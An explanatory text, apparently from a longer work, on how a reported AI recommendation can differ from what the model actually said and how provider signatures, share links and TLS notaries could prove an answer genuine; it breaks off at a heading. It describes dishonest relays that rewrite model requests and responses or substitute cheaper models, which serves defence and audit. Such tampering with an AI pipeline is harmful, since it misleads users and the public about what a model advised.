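# Verifying that a reported AI recommendation is what the model actually said

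## How can a report of an AI's advice differ from what the AI said?

A reported AI recommendation is a statement, usually by an official, a manager or a firm, that an AI system advised some course of action. The system is now most often a large language model, a program that has learned from a huge body of text how to continue whatever text it receives, and the advice is the continuation. Such statements have become common in public life. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, an inquiry by the research and campaigning group AlgorithmWatch into chatbot use in the German, Swiss and British governments, describes one by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz. He told an audience that he had tried an AI tool on his government's pension reform and that its suggestions were astonishing, "even down to specific wording", but he gave no details of the tool. AlgorithmWatch worries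 about officials passing chatbot answers up to ministers without anyone weighing the trade-offs in them.

A verifier is anyone who checks such a report against evidence, such as a superior, a court, an auditor, a journalist or a citizen. The verifier checks whether the report matches the AI's answer, not whether the advice was good. Earlier in 2026, American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East, acting on intelligence that it carried parts for nuclear weapons. Commanders called off the operation after officials worked out that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which relayed a CNN report from four anonymous sources. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) adds that an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked the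 chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest. Neither outlet reports that the analyst misquoted the chatbot. A perfect record of the exchange would have contained the same mistake, though it might have let the commanders see sooner that their intelligence was a chatbot's reading of a cargo list.

### The path of an answer

Suppose a council asks a model what to do about a cracked road bridge. The model replies: "Keep the bridge open to cars for now. Ban lorries today. Close it if Friday's inspection shows the crack has grown. I have not seen the load calculations." The council's leader then tells the press that the AI said to keep the bridge open.

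Several parties handled the answer before the public heard of it. The provider runs the model and returns its answers. The operator, here the council, builds the model into its own service or office work and controls the questions. A relay may pass requests and answers between them, and it can read both.

| Who holds the answer | What they can change | What the next person receives |
|---|---|---|
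| Provider | The choice of model, hidden instructions, filters on the answer | A text, with a label that names the model |
| Relay | The question on its way in, the answer on its way out, the label | A text that looks as if it came straight from the provider |
| Operator's software | Standing instructions, attached documents, the length and layout of the answer | A page on a screen |
| Staff member | The question, the number of attempts, the passage to copy | A memo or an email |
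| Manager | The summary | A paragraph in a briefing |
| Official | The public wording | One sentence |

Encryption does little about this. It protects the text from outsiders in transit, but the relay decrypts whatever it receives and re-encrypts it before passing it on, so the operator's software can check only its connection to the relay. Real systems can have at least as many layers. AlgorithmWatch notes that Redbox, a chatbot for British civil servants that the government began to wind down in 2025, was a wrapper around models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the consultancy Accenture had helped to develop it. In-house tools like this also reshape answers by design, for instance into a Cabinet note. Some organisations run a downloadable model on their own machines, which makes them both provider and operator.

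When someone describes an AI's answer at a press conference, the public hears only the description. The provider has the answer itself but does not attend. Information passes along in the same way with an AI-drafted police report or a chatbot record from the White House, though different people receive it.

The answer also depends on things that a quotation alone leaves out. A model responds to all the text it receives, which is called the prompt. This includes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the staff member at the screen usually cannot see. Even the same full prompt can produce different advice a minute later, because of sampling. The model builds its text roughly a word at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next word, and the software then draws one partly at random. After "Keep the bridge", for example, "open" might have a probability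 of 70% and "closed" 20%. A different draw early on can change the rest of the answer.

Asking a model the same question again gives only weak evidence of what it answered before. An anonymous Reddit user posted that the Pentagon's chatbot had called an order to kill two survivors of a boat strike illegal. Futurism's *Strike One* reports that the news outlet SAN then found a military source with access to the same chatbot, who got a similar answer. This makes the post more believable, because it suggests that the chatbot tends to answer that way, but it can't prove that the anonymous user had the exchange or that the chatbot used those words.

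### Seven kinds of misreport

*Invention* is reporting an answer that no AI gave. To borrow the AI's authority, the council leader announces that it recommends keeping the bridge open, although nobody at the council has asked a model about it. Defense One (2026) describes Wharton research in which people relied on a model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers named "cognitive surrender". It also describes a Princeton paper on how flattering chatbots give their users a false sense of confidence. Both studies looked at people who use a chatbot themselves, so they don't show whether "the AI recommends" has the same influence on people who hear it second-hand. That is plausible, though, and an official can invent a recommendation in the hope that it will.

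*Alteration* changes the words of a real answer. For example, "Ban lorries today" becomes "consider limits on lorries", which suits a haulage firm, or a manager who would rather not put up barriers before the weekend. Anyone in the table can alter an answer, and so can the software. People who receive the text later have no original to compare it with.

The leader in the example misreported the answer by *omission*. The answer did include "Keep the bridge open", but the leader left out the limit to cars, the lorry ban, the condition about Friday and the statement that the model lacked the load calculations. Leaving these out may only make the report shorter, or it may spare the speaker an awkward duty to act. The tariffs that the Trump administration announced in April 2025 may be a real example. Observers worked out a formula that would produce the odd figures, then found that several chatbots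 give the same formula when asked how to fix trade deficits, along with warnings that it is crude and risky. If officials did take the formula from a chatbot, they left out the warnings, but AlgorithmWatch, which reports the story, says the link can't be proved.

*Selection among repeated runs* is possible because a model's answers are sampled, so the same question can produce different advice. Suppose a leader has already decided to keep a bridge open, and the model advises closing it in eight runs out of ten and keeping it open in the other two. A leader who asks once has a 20% chance of getting the answer they want. If they ask *n* times, in a fresh conversation each time, the chance of getting it at least once is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is about 89% for ten attempts. They can then quote a genuine answer in full and still misrepresent what the model usually advises.

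*A slanted question* can get the wanted answer in one attempt. The council's prompt might read: "Local shops will fail if the bridge closes. Explain why it can stay open." AlgorithmWatch tested how much this kind of framing can change an answer. It gave a model two invented emails from politicians' offices, each asking for an evidence-based view on AI regulation. The model found the case for strong regulation better supported when replying to the office of Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat, and the case for caution better supported when replying to the office of Merz, a Christian Democrat. It gave medium confidence both times. Each email also stated the office's own leaning, so the test can't show whether the politician's name or the stated leaning changed the answer. A council that wanted a particular result could supply both cues. In a cleaner comparison, a model rated the same argument for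 nuclear power at 0.78 out of 1 when the prompt credited it to a university institute, and at 0.58 when the prompt credited it to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. These tests were small, and similar changes elsewhere made no such difference.

With *a substituted model*, the report names the wrong model. The leader credits a top model, but a cheaper, weaker one wrote the four sentences. The council may be responsible, or it may not know. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, lists among its threats a provider that silently swaps in a less capable model to save money. In that case, the leader repeats the false label in good faith.

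*False denial* occurs when someone claims that a model did not give an answer that it did give. For example, after a lorry breaks through a bridge deck, a council might falsely insist that no AI ever advised a lorry ban. People who ignored a warning gain most from false denial, though a provider might also want to disown a harmful answer. A milder dispute arose in Germany after the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he uses chatbots to structure his thoughts, often for an hour or two a day. When AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts under freedom-of-information rules, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his function as minister. Both statements may be true if "function" is read narrowly enough, but AlgorithmWatch finds it hard to see how such use could fall outside the job.

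Avoiding blame is as strong a motive for misreporting an AI's advice as gaining authority. After a collapse, a leader who says "we followed the AI's advice" shifts the blame to a machine, whether the leader invented the advice, left out the lorry ban, or kept asking until the AI gave the answer they wanted.

### What a verifier may want proved

The statement "The AI said to keep the bridge open" contains several claims, and proving one may not prove the others. Checking that the model returned these exact words would expose invented or altered advice. Checking that the words came from this model would expose the substitution of another model. Proof that the words answered this prompt lets the verifier read the question and judge its slant, if the system prompt is included.

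The time of the exchange matters because advice can go out of date. Every word of an answer could be genuine even if it came from the month before the crack appeared, or if the council obtained it the morning after a collapse and then backdated it. Sharif lists both replaying old answers and falsifying timestamps as dangers.

The claim that nothing relevant is missing is the hardest to verify. It covers the other three sentences, the other nine runs, and perhaps a later message in which an engineer supplied the load calculations and the model changed its advice. Inspecting a single genuine answer cannot settle whether anything else was left out.

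Attempts to prove these claims use two tools from cryptography. One is a hash, a short fingerprint of a text that changes if any character changes. A common method, SHA-256, turns text of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Replacing "today" with "soon" in the bridge answer would produce a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. A verifier with a trustworthy hash of the original can therefore tell whether the council's copy matches it. The hash alone doesn't show who made it, since anyone can compute the hash of any text, including an invented one.

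A digital signature fills that gap. It is a value that only the holder of a private key can make and that anyone can check with the matching public key. The signer normally hashes the text and computes the signature from the hash, so the check fails if the text changes. In Sharif's scheme, the provider would sign a single record containing the hash of the answer, the hash of the request, the name of the model and the time. Such a signed record is called an attestation. Because one signature would cover both the request and the answer, the provider could not deny giving the answer, and the council could not pretend to have asked something else. Sharif's text was a single-author working document due to expire in October 2026.

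### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attack killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children; other counts are higher. US Central Command, which directed the campaign, was using Palantir's intelligence and targeting platform, the Maven Smart System, which drew on Anthropic's language model, Claude. Within days, *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command had used Claude for target identification, among other tasks.

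The first detailed accounts of the Iran school strike downplayed AI's role. In March, Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues reported in *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* that officers had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, citing people briefed on a preliminary military inquiry. Officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause. According to the article, Claude helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. Albergotti (2026) went further in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Citing former officers and people familiar with the campaign, he blamed the people who compile target lists over many years and reported that an internet search could have turned up the school.

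By September the emphasis had shifted to staff's overreliance on AI. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarised a Bloomberg investigation that drew on officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. According to those officials, some staff at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated records, though it is unclear why they thought it would. The site went into Maven under its old label, as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and came out as a recommended target for the first day. An analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not linked to the main targeting database.

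These accounts conflict less than their headlines do. Stale data appears in both, and officers can trust a tool too much even when it works as its makers intended. The stale data is also the best-supported part of the story, because satellite images show the school's separate entrances and its playground. The headline of International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) obscured this by mentioning only the AI system, while the summary below it named outdated intelligence and staff cuts as well as reliance on Palantir's system. The headline also attributed the blame to the Pentagon, which had published no finding.

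Torpey reports that a Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg the company was not responsible for the quality of the data in Maven or for detecting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed that its software had failed. After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies.

*Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (The Next Web, 2026) quotes a June Bloomberg interview with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. "We don't know exactly how these models were used," Amodei said. He added that the company's principle is that a human makes the final decision, and that he thought the military had followed it in this case. The Next Web objects that someone who does not know how the military used the model cannot know whether the military followed the principle. The objection seems right, even allowing for Amodei's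 "I think". The Next Web also says that Maven uses Claude and other tools to generate and rank targets, which does not fit well with what Barnes and colleagues had reported in March.

An officer benefits if people put some of the blame on the software, Palantir benefits if they blame the data, and Anthropic benefits if a human made the choice. None of them has published a record that an outsider could check. The public still doesn't know what Maven displayed about the site, whether "recommended" meant a place in a ranked list or a sentence of advice, or whether it came with a warning about the age of the data. There is also no public evidence on whether Claude processed a document about the school or, if it did, what prompt it received. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the defense secretary what part Maven and other AI tools had played in identifying the site. By late September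 the Pentagon had given no public answer, citing the investigation, and it had still not released the findings as of 26 November, according to O'Connor.

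## What does a provider's signature on an answer prove?

Suppose a journalist doubts the council leader's claim that the AI said to keep the bridge open. If the provider had signed the model's answer, the council could hand over the signed answer, and the journalist could check the signature without trusting the council or asking the provider for anything. The cryptography for this is decades old. The harder questions are what the provider should sign and whether it wants such evidence to exist.

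### Signing and checking the bridge answer

The provider sends the four sentences about the bridge inside a larger file, which also holds details such as the model's name and a reference number. The file is usually JSON, a text format made of labelled fields. Software can reorder those fields or add spaces without changing what they mean, but either change would alter the hash. The provider and the journalist therefore have to agree on an exact sequence of bytes, the numbers in which a computer stores text, before either hashes it.

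Two proposals differ on what the provider should sign. In *AEX*, Guan (2026) first applies a published rule that puts the fields into a fixed order and removes optional spacing, so harmless changes to either in transit don't invalidate the signature. In *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register*, Flores (2026) has the provider sign the exact bytes it sends, because two programs that tidy up the same file may treat spaces and separators differently. Signing exact bytes is simpler, but Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rewriting the Response Path* that a signature over the raw bytes of a whole response fails as soon as an honest relay reorders one field.

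The provider next builds a record like the one in Sharif's scheme, with a random value from the asker added.

| In the record | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Hash of the answer | Someone could change the words |
| Hash of the request | The council could pair the answer with a different question |
| Name of the model | The provider would have made no claim about which model answered |
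| Time of signing | The council could pass off last month's answer as today's |
| Random value from the asker | A relay could send back an old signed answer to the same question |

The random value, called a nonce, is a long number that the council's software generates for this one request. The provider copies it into the record. If a relay returned an answer from an earlier exchange, the council's software would detect that the number didn't match.

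The provider then signs the hash of the record. The arithmetic is easiest to see in RSA, an older signature method, with unrealistically small numbers. Suppose the provider publishes 55 and 3 as its public key and keeps 27 secret, and the hash is 7. The provider divides 7²⁷ by 55 and uses the remainder, 28, as the signature. To check it, the journalist cubes 28 to get 21,952, divides by 55 and gets a remainder of 7, which matches the hash.

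Suppose the council changes "Ban lorries today" to "Ban lorries soon". The journalist hashes the altered answer, and the result no longer matches the hash in the record. If the council edits the record too, the record's own hash changes, say to 12, but the signature still gives 7, so the check fails. To forge a valid signature, the council would need a number whose cube leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 55. Anyone could find one by trial and error, but real RSA keys use numbers of 600 digits or more in place of 55, and nobody knows a practical way to do it with those. AEX and AIRP both use Ed25519, which is faster and uses different arithmetic, but the journalist checks the signature in much the same way.

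A failed check doesn't show which word changed or whether anyone meant harm. A stray space is enough to make the check fail, so a memo with the four sentences pasted into it may not match the signature, and the council has to keep the original file.

The journalist also needs the right public key. A key that arrives with the answer shows only that whoever made the file had a key. In AEX, the checking software fetches keys from a standard address on the signer's website. The verifier must decide separately which signers to trust, because a stranger's valid signature on the bridge advice would not show that it came from the provider.

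### Questions, streams and rewrites

Requests often change before they reach a model. An organisation's own gateway may add a tracking number, fill in default settings or insert standing instructions, and any of these changes would break a strict match between what the council asked and what the provider received. Guan therefore lets the asker choose whether the signature covers the whole request, the whole request minus certain named fields, or only certain named fields. The last option also records which of the named fields were missing. If the council named a field for attached documents but attached none, and someone on the way added an engineer's reassuring note there, the request hashes would no longer match.

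The asker can also mark the signature as required. A service that cannot sign should then return an error instead of sending an unsigned answer.

Chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still writing it, which creates another difficulty, since a provider can't sign text that doesn't exist yet. Guan links the pieces with a chain of hashes. In simplified form:

- chain₀ = hash(request)
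- chainᵢ = hash(chainᵢ₋₁, hash(i, pieceᵢ))

If the bridge answer arrives as four pieces, one per sentence, the provider signs chain₄ at the end. If someone removes the lorry ban, the recipient's software computes a different chain₂, which changes chain₃ and everything after it. Swapping two sentences has the same effect. If the stream stops after "Keep the bridge open to cars for now", the closing signature is missing, and the software can report that the answer is incomplete. This matters because the first sentence alone reads very much like what the leader told the press. A provider may also sign checkpoints, so that the software can confirm that the part it received is genuine even when the end is missing.

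Some rewriting is legitimate. A council's gateway might remove a resident's name from an answer, or turn a streamed answer into a single file. AEX handles these changes with signed receipts. The provider signs the hash of its original answer, and the gateway signs a receipt that links this hash to the hash of the new version. Any later intermediary that changes the answer adds its own receipt, and the chain must run unbroken from the provider's text to the text on the screen. AEX also uses receipts when a trusted intermediary rewrites a request.

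A receipt shows who changed an answer, but Guan says the scheme cannot establish that the change was correct, reasonable or minimal. A gateway could cut the bridge advice down to its first sentence and still issue a valid receipt. The verifier would still know that a different original had existed, and could recognise it later, because the receipt contains its hash.

### Noticing a missing signature

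Anyone who alters a signed answer can simply remove the signature, and the altered text then looks like any other unsigned text. Email had the same problem, and Flores borrows its three-part remedy. Under DKIM, the sender's mail system signs each message, and the domain's owner publishes the public key in DNS, the internet's directory of domain names. SPF is a published list of the servers that may send mail for a domain. DMARC lets the domain's owner specify what receivers should do with mail that fails both checks.

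AIRP has a counterpart for each. Its Provenance Seal is the signature, which covers the answer, the request hash, the model, the provider, the time and the asker's random value. Its Serving Register is a signed list of each provider's public keys, its models and the addresses that may serve those models. The register also records each provider's sealing policy, either "all" or "none". A provider that declares "all" commits to sealing every response, so software must refuse to attribute an unsealed response to it.

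Sealing every answer would also help the journalist, because a leader who quotes the provider's model should then be able to produce a seal. If the leader can't, they either lost the file or never had it, and the journalist can ask which happened.

Whoever publishes the register could in principle invent keys for a provider and sign anything in its name. To prevent this, the provider puts a hash of its real keys in its own DNS record, so a forger would need to control both the register and the DNS record. The software must also look up the provider it meant to contact, not the one named in the seal.

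AIRP lets an answer pass through a relay. The recipient can still verify the seal, and the software reports the relay's address next to the provider's name. If a relay sold the council a top model but used a cheaper one, it would have to either pass on a seal naming the cheaper model or remove the seal, which would trigger the policy.

The random value protects only the asker, because the journalist didn't choose it and can't tell whether it is the right one. Flores accepts this and writes that a third party learns only that the provider served these bytes in some exchange. The seal also doesn't name the asker, so a council could show the journalist a genuine answer that somebody else obtained about a different bridge. The journalist could expose this by demanding the full request and comparing its hash.

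AIRP is one person's draft, dated 7 August 2026 and due to expire in February 2027. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, hosts such drafts without endorsing them and has not adopted this one. Open-source software exists for checking seals, with a mock provider for testing, but nobody operates a real register.

### What signing costs

Guan tested AEX on a single computer, using a program that simulated the model. The test covered five scenarios, including a plain answer, a streamed answer and an answer rewritten by an intermediary, with 20 measured runs of each. All 100 answers passed verification. The median verification time ranged from 0.495 milliseconds for a plain answer to 1.491 milliseconds for a rewritten stream. These times exclude signing, and the test can't show how the scheme would behave across a large provider's data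 centres.

Luo and colleagues give a better figure for the delay that signing adds. Their sign-c defence against dishonest relays added a median of 2.97 milliseconds per call on widely used relay software, 1.96 of them for the signature, or 0.0167% of the time the model took. Sign-c signs the commands that a model issues to other software but not its prose, so it would not protect the wording of the bridge advice.

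A three-millisecond delay is too small to notice in an answer that takes many seconds. The delay can't be what keeps providers from signing answers, though managing the signing keys securely is a separate expense.

### What the signer vouches for

The schemes' designers acknowledge that a provider's signature doesn't prove which model produced an answer. Flores writes that a seal "is not evidence that the named model actually performed the computation". If a provider runs a cheap model and records the name of an expensive one, the signature is still valid. AntSeed, which runs a marketplace where independent sellers offer access to models, similarly says that signed responses prove who served which bytes. Establishing which model ran requires separate methods.

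Providers often use one public name for several versions of a model and change which version it refers to over time. A seal with only that name shows that one of the versions answered, but not which one, so Flores asks providers to register an identifier for each fixed version.

A signature also doesn't rule out a hidden prompt. The request hash covers what the provider received, and the provider can add its own instructions afterwards. Guan says that AEX cannot rule out hidden prompts, private document searches or policy text on the provider's side, and does not guarantee that the answer is true. The signature would be just as valid if the model was wrong about the crack. An official could still present a "verified" badge as if the provider had endorsed the advice. Flores foresees something like this, and recommends that software describe a valid seal as showing where an answer came from,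 and avoid language that suggests the answer is correct or safe.

A signature helps a customer hold a provider accountable for mislabeling a model. Without one, the provider can deny having done so, but a signed answer gives the deceived customer what Flores calls "a durable, attributable artifact". This may deter a company with a reputation to lose, but it does less to deter an unknown signer. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) similarly notes that the protection depends on what gets signed and which signers the client trusts. If the council runs the model on its own machines, it is vouching for itself when it signs the bridge advice.

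Signatures work best against two of the seven kinds of misreport, invention and alteration, as long as the audience expects a signature and someone checks it. They expose omission if the verifier gets the whole answer, and a slanted question if the verifier gets the whole request. If a leader runs the model ten times and shows only one answer, the signature on that answer doesn't reveal the other nine runs, because each run has its own valid signature. Signatures give only partial protection against false denial. A provider can't credibly deny an answer it signed, but a council that holds the only copy of an awkward answer can delete it.

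A valid signature can later become invalid. Anyone who steals a provider's secret key can sign anything with any date, so AIRP invalidates every signature made with a stolen key, including old ones. Flores concedes that an outsider can't tell a real theft from one the provider claims for convenience. An inquiry into a bridge collapse might open two years after the AI gave its advice, and by then the provider could have reported the key stolen. The draft recommends that verifiers save their result on the day they check a signature, along with the register they used. It leaves a permanent public history of the register to future work.

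### Which providers sign

As of late 2026, no major provider appears to sign its answers. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) says that users cannot currently check whether a response came from the model a developer names or from a substitute chosen by a routing service. If the large providers signed their answers, users could detect at least that substitution. As of August, Flores knew of no provider that did so. The blog post *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* describes an April study that found no major provider signing the commands its models issue to other software.

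Anthropic announced FlashProve, a research system that would prove which model produced an answer even if the provider lied. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*, reports no plans to deploy it at Anthropic or any other lab. The Ukrainian article also quotes an example from the researchers, similar to the council's case, in which a firm says a suitable model approved its business plan and a reader has no way to check.

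At least one smaller company is an exception. EigenLabs' *Verify Signature*, an undated help page, states that every response from its EigenAI service carries a signature. The signed text joins a network number, the model's name, the prompt and the answer without separators, so nothing marks where the prompt ends and the answer begins. It also includes no time and no random value from the asker. EigenLabs tells users that a successful check proves the model is authentic, but a signature alone can't prove that.

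Anyone who runs a model on their own server can also sign its answers with *llm_sign*, a free software library. It reuses the certificate that already identifies the server to web browsers, so it needs no new register of keys.

Customers of the large providers can do less. In *Feature request*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a developer wanted to prove to an outsider that a text had really come from OpenAI. OpenAI can store the response, but only the developer's own project can retrieve it. If the developer sent a screenshot, the file or a hash, the outsider would still have to take the developer's word that it was real. The developer asked OpenAI for either a signature or a public page showing the stored answer. Most journalists would find the page simpler to use. But the developer also wanted to be able to withdraw the page later, and a council with that option could take it down when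 faced with uncomfortable questions.

### The case for leaving answers unsigned

Much of the public argument about why providers don't sign comes from outsiders, so some of it is guesswork about motive. One reply in *Feature request* objected that the signing keys would leak, because OpenAI's models run on thousands of servers in many data centres, some belonging to other companies, and every server would need a copy. The developer responded that a separate, tightly guarded service could sign each answer after the model had finished. That seems to meet the objection, although somebody would still have to staff the service, replace its keys and deal with thefts.

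The same user asked why signing would make OpenAI more money than not signing, which is harder to answer. The developer suggested that audits, competitions and research would become easier to run on OpenAI's models, but this mostly benefits people who check answers, not those who pay for them. A signed answer is also easier to pass on, and the provider earns nothing from the people who receive it that way. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that workable defences have to suit the incentives of users, relays and providers. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) assumes that customers and relays can't count on providers to add anything for their sake.

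Liability is another plausible reason. If the model had told the council that the bridge was safe for lorries, an injured party could use a signed copy as evidence in court. But a court can often order a provider to produce its own records, so the signature mainly saves the injured party from having to request them. Signing could also protect the provider. When an official invents a harmful recommendation, a provider that signs every answer can point to the missing signature instead of only denying that the model said it.

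The most serious objection concerns privacy, and it has already come up with email. In October 2016 WikiLeaks published emails stolen from John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. Some Democrats suggested that some of the emails were doctored. Robert Graham, a security researcher, then showed that the DKIM signature on one disputed message was still valid. In 2020 the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that this use of DKIM was accidental and harmful. Engineers had built it to help mail servers filter out spam and forgeries on arrival, but the signatures could still be checked years later, which made stolen mail more valuable to blackmailers. Green asked Google to change its signing keys regularly and publish the old secret ones. Anyone could then forge an old message, so an old signature would prove nothing, while new mail would stay protected. But reporters would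 lose a way to confirm leaks that the public has good reason to see.

The objection only partly applies to AI answers. A DKIM signature helps tie a sender to words they expected to stay private, whereas an AIRP seal ties a company to words its machine produced. The seal doesn't name the asker, and it holds the question only as a hash. A thief who has both the seal and the prompt can still prove that the prompt is real. Guan warns that outsiders may also confirm a short or predictable request by guessing it. AEX reduces this risk by mixing a random value from the asker into the request hash, which AIRP does not do.

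Publishing old signing keys, as Green proposed for email, would let anyone forge old signatures, so they would no longer prove what the AI said. That would protect a minister who uses a chatbot to think aloud. It would also destroy the evidence about the bridge, since people tend to ask what the AI advised only after something has gone wrong, often long after.

Signing on request is a better compromise. In AEX, the provider signs only when the asker wants it to, so private conversations leave no signed record. The drawback is that a missing signature is no longer suspicious. Under AIRP's "all" policy, a leader who quotes the AI without a signature must explain why it is missing, but under AEX the leader can truthfully say that nobody at the council asked for one.

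## Can an answer be proved genuine if the provider signs nothing?

Without a provider's signature, a council that wants to prove what a model said about a bridge usually has to offer a screenshot, pasted text or a link. A court may be able to obtain the provider's own records. A few newer cryptographic methods also need no signature from the provider.

### Screenshots, share links and court orders

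Anyone can edit a screenshot or pasted text, so neither settles a dispute. But a screenshot commits the council to exact words that others can later check against a better record.

A share link is stronger evidence. The provider hosts a copy of the conversation on its own website, and the user shares the address. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ* presents these links as a replacement for screenshots. The council can't edit a page on OpenAI's site, so a journalist who checks that the address is OpenAI's has good reason to believe that ChatGPT produced the text, though the user may have told it what to say.

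The council still decides what the page includes. According to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, as it stood in December 2026, a link from a personal account displays the conversation as it was when the user created or last updated the link. If an engineer later supplied the load calculations and the model changed its advice, the link could go on displaying the old advice. A user can also share a single response without the rest of the conversation. Links from an organisation's workspace can pick up later messages automatically, but only members of that workspace can open them. (OpenAI's *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ (Enterprise Version)*, an older page, says that later messages don't appear automatically, so an organisation should test its own links.)

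The shared page disappears if the user deletes the link, the conversation or the account. Visitors then get a "404 Not Found" error, as Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's sharing feature has privacy risks* notes. But anyone who has continued the shared conversation keeps a copy in their own account, so a journalist who receives a link should continue the conversation straight away.

| Evidence | Who could have forged it | Who could make it disappear |
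|---|---|---|
| Screenshot or pasted text | Anyone | Whoever holds the copies |
| Share link | The provider | The account holder or the provider |
| Provider's records, produced to a court | The provider | The provider, and perhaps a user who deletes the chat in time |

### Why an encrypted connection is not evidence

The council's software reaches the provider over TLS, the encryption behind the padlock in a web browser. When the connection opens, the provider's server proves its identity with a digital signature. That signature covers only the opening exchange, known as the handshake, so it doesn't give the council signed evidence of the model's answer. The council's software and the server then compute the same secret keys and use them for everything that follows.

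The server computes a tag from each block of text and a key it shares with the council, then attaches the tag to the block. The council's software recomputes the tag. If the two tags match, the text must have come from the server, because no one else has the key and the council knows it didn't write the text.

The journalist doesn't know that, because the council could change "Ban lorries today" to "Ban lorries soon" and compute a valid tag for the new version. *DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) treats this as the main obstacle to proving where web data came from. *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026), a post by TLSNotary, an open-source project working on the problem, concludes that a session the user ran alone is no more convincing than a screenshot. Cryptography applied afterwards can't fix this, so a witness has to take part while the session is running.

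### Splitting the key with a notary

TLSNotary (2025) traces its method to a forum post of April 2013 by Dan Smidt, who wanted bitcoin traders to be able to prove that a bank transfer had happened. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the TLSNotary of the time worked only with outdated versions of TLS. Their own system, DECO, and the present TLSNotary both bring in a third party, here called the notary, that holds part of the key. For the bridge question, a simplified session would go like this:

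1. The council's software and the notary carry out the handshake with the provider together, and each ends up with a share of the session keys. If a key were the number 58, the council might hold 31 and the notary 27, and neither could work out the total alone.
2. The council writes its question. The two computers encrypt it by multi-party computation, a technique for calculating a result from several parties' secrets without any of them revealing theirs.
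3. The encrypted answer arrives. Before the council has the full key, it gives the notary a value that fixes the contents of the answer, called a commitment. It can't compute a valid tag for a different answer with only part of the key.
4. The notary signs an attestation that includes the commitment.
5. The council gives the journalist the attestation and the text. The journalist checks the notary's signature, confirms that the server's certificate belongs to the provider, and compares the text with the commitment.

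The provider doesn't have to cooperate, and the connection looks much like any other to its server. The notary can't read the question or the answer. TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the notary learns the time of the session, the length of the messages and a few technical details, but not which website the council contacted. If the council connects through a relay, the certificate names the relay, and the attestation covers only what the relay sent.

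The council can hide parts of the exchange, such as its account password or a resident's name, and use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the visible parts match the session. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. But the council could also hide everything except "Keep the bridge open to cars for now", and the proof would still be valid. Zhang and colleagues recognised that excerpts could be quoted out of context, and their remedy is to prove where in the file an excerpt appeared, for example in the field that holds the answer. This would stop the council from passing off part of its own question as the model's reply, but the council could still leave out the lorry ban. A journalist should therefore ask for the whole answer and the whole request, as with a provider's signature.

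### What a notarised answer costs

TLSNotary now offers a faster alternative, described in its *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026). The notary relays and records the encrypted traffic between the council and the provider, without holding any part of the key. Afterwards the council gives a zero-knowledge proof that it knows the secret from which both ends derived the session keys, that those keys fit the closing messages of the recorded handshake, and that the recorded answer was encrypted under the same keys.

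This "proxy mode" works only if the notary reached the real provider. Someone who controlled the network between them could redirect the traffic to a fake server. The provider might also block the notary, because many websites refuse connections from data centres.

TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) compared the two modes on an exchange with a 1 KB request and a 2 KB response. The bridge question and answer would be about that size.

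| Connection | Split key | Proxy mode |
|---|---|---|
| Home cable | 14.5 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| 5G mobile | 10.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| Fibre | 3.6 seconds | 1.0 second |

Most of the difference comes from about 30 MB of data that the split-key method uploads before the handshake begins. On a slow connection of 5 megabits per second, the upload alone takes around 52 seconds.

Those tests didn't involve a language model. In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) used the split-key method to notarise calls to commercial models. They used fast data-centre connections and prepared some of the sessions in advance. A first message to Claude Haiku 4.5 took 2.46 seconds, compared with 1.80 seconds without a notary. The 32nd message took 6.61 seconds, because each request resends the whole conversation and the notarised transcript keeps growing.

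A few seconds hardly matter when deciding whether to close a bridge, but size limits could matter more. The public notary in Grigor and colleagues' tests accepted only 4 KB of upload per session, roughly 700 words of English, which is too little for a question with a long inspection report attached. Their own notaries allowed 64 KB in each direction.

TLSNotary also supports only TLS 1.2, not the newer TLS 1.3. The roadmap from PSE, the Ethereum research group behind the project, lists work on TLS 1.3 as paused. If a provider stopped accepting TLS 1.2, the council could no longer notarise its answers with TLSNotary.

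### Trusting the notary

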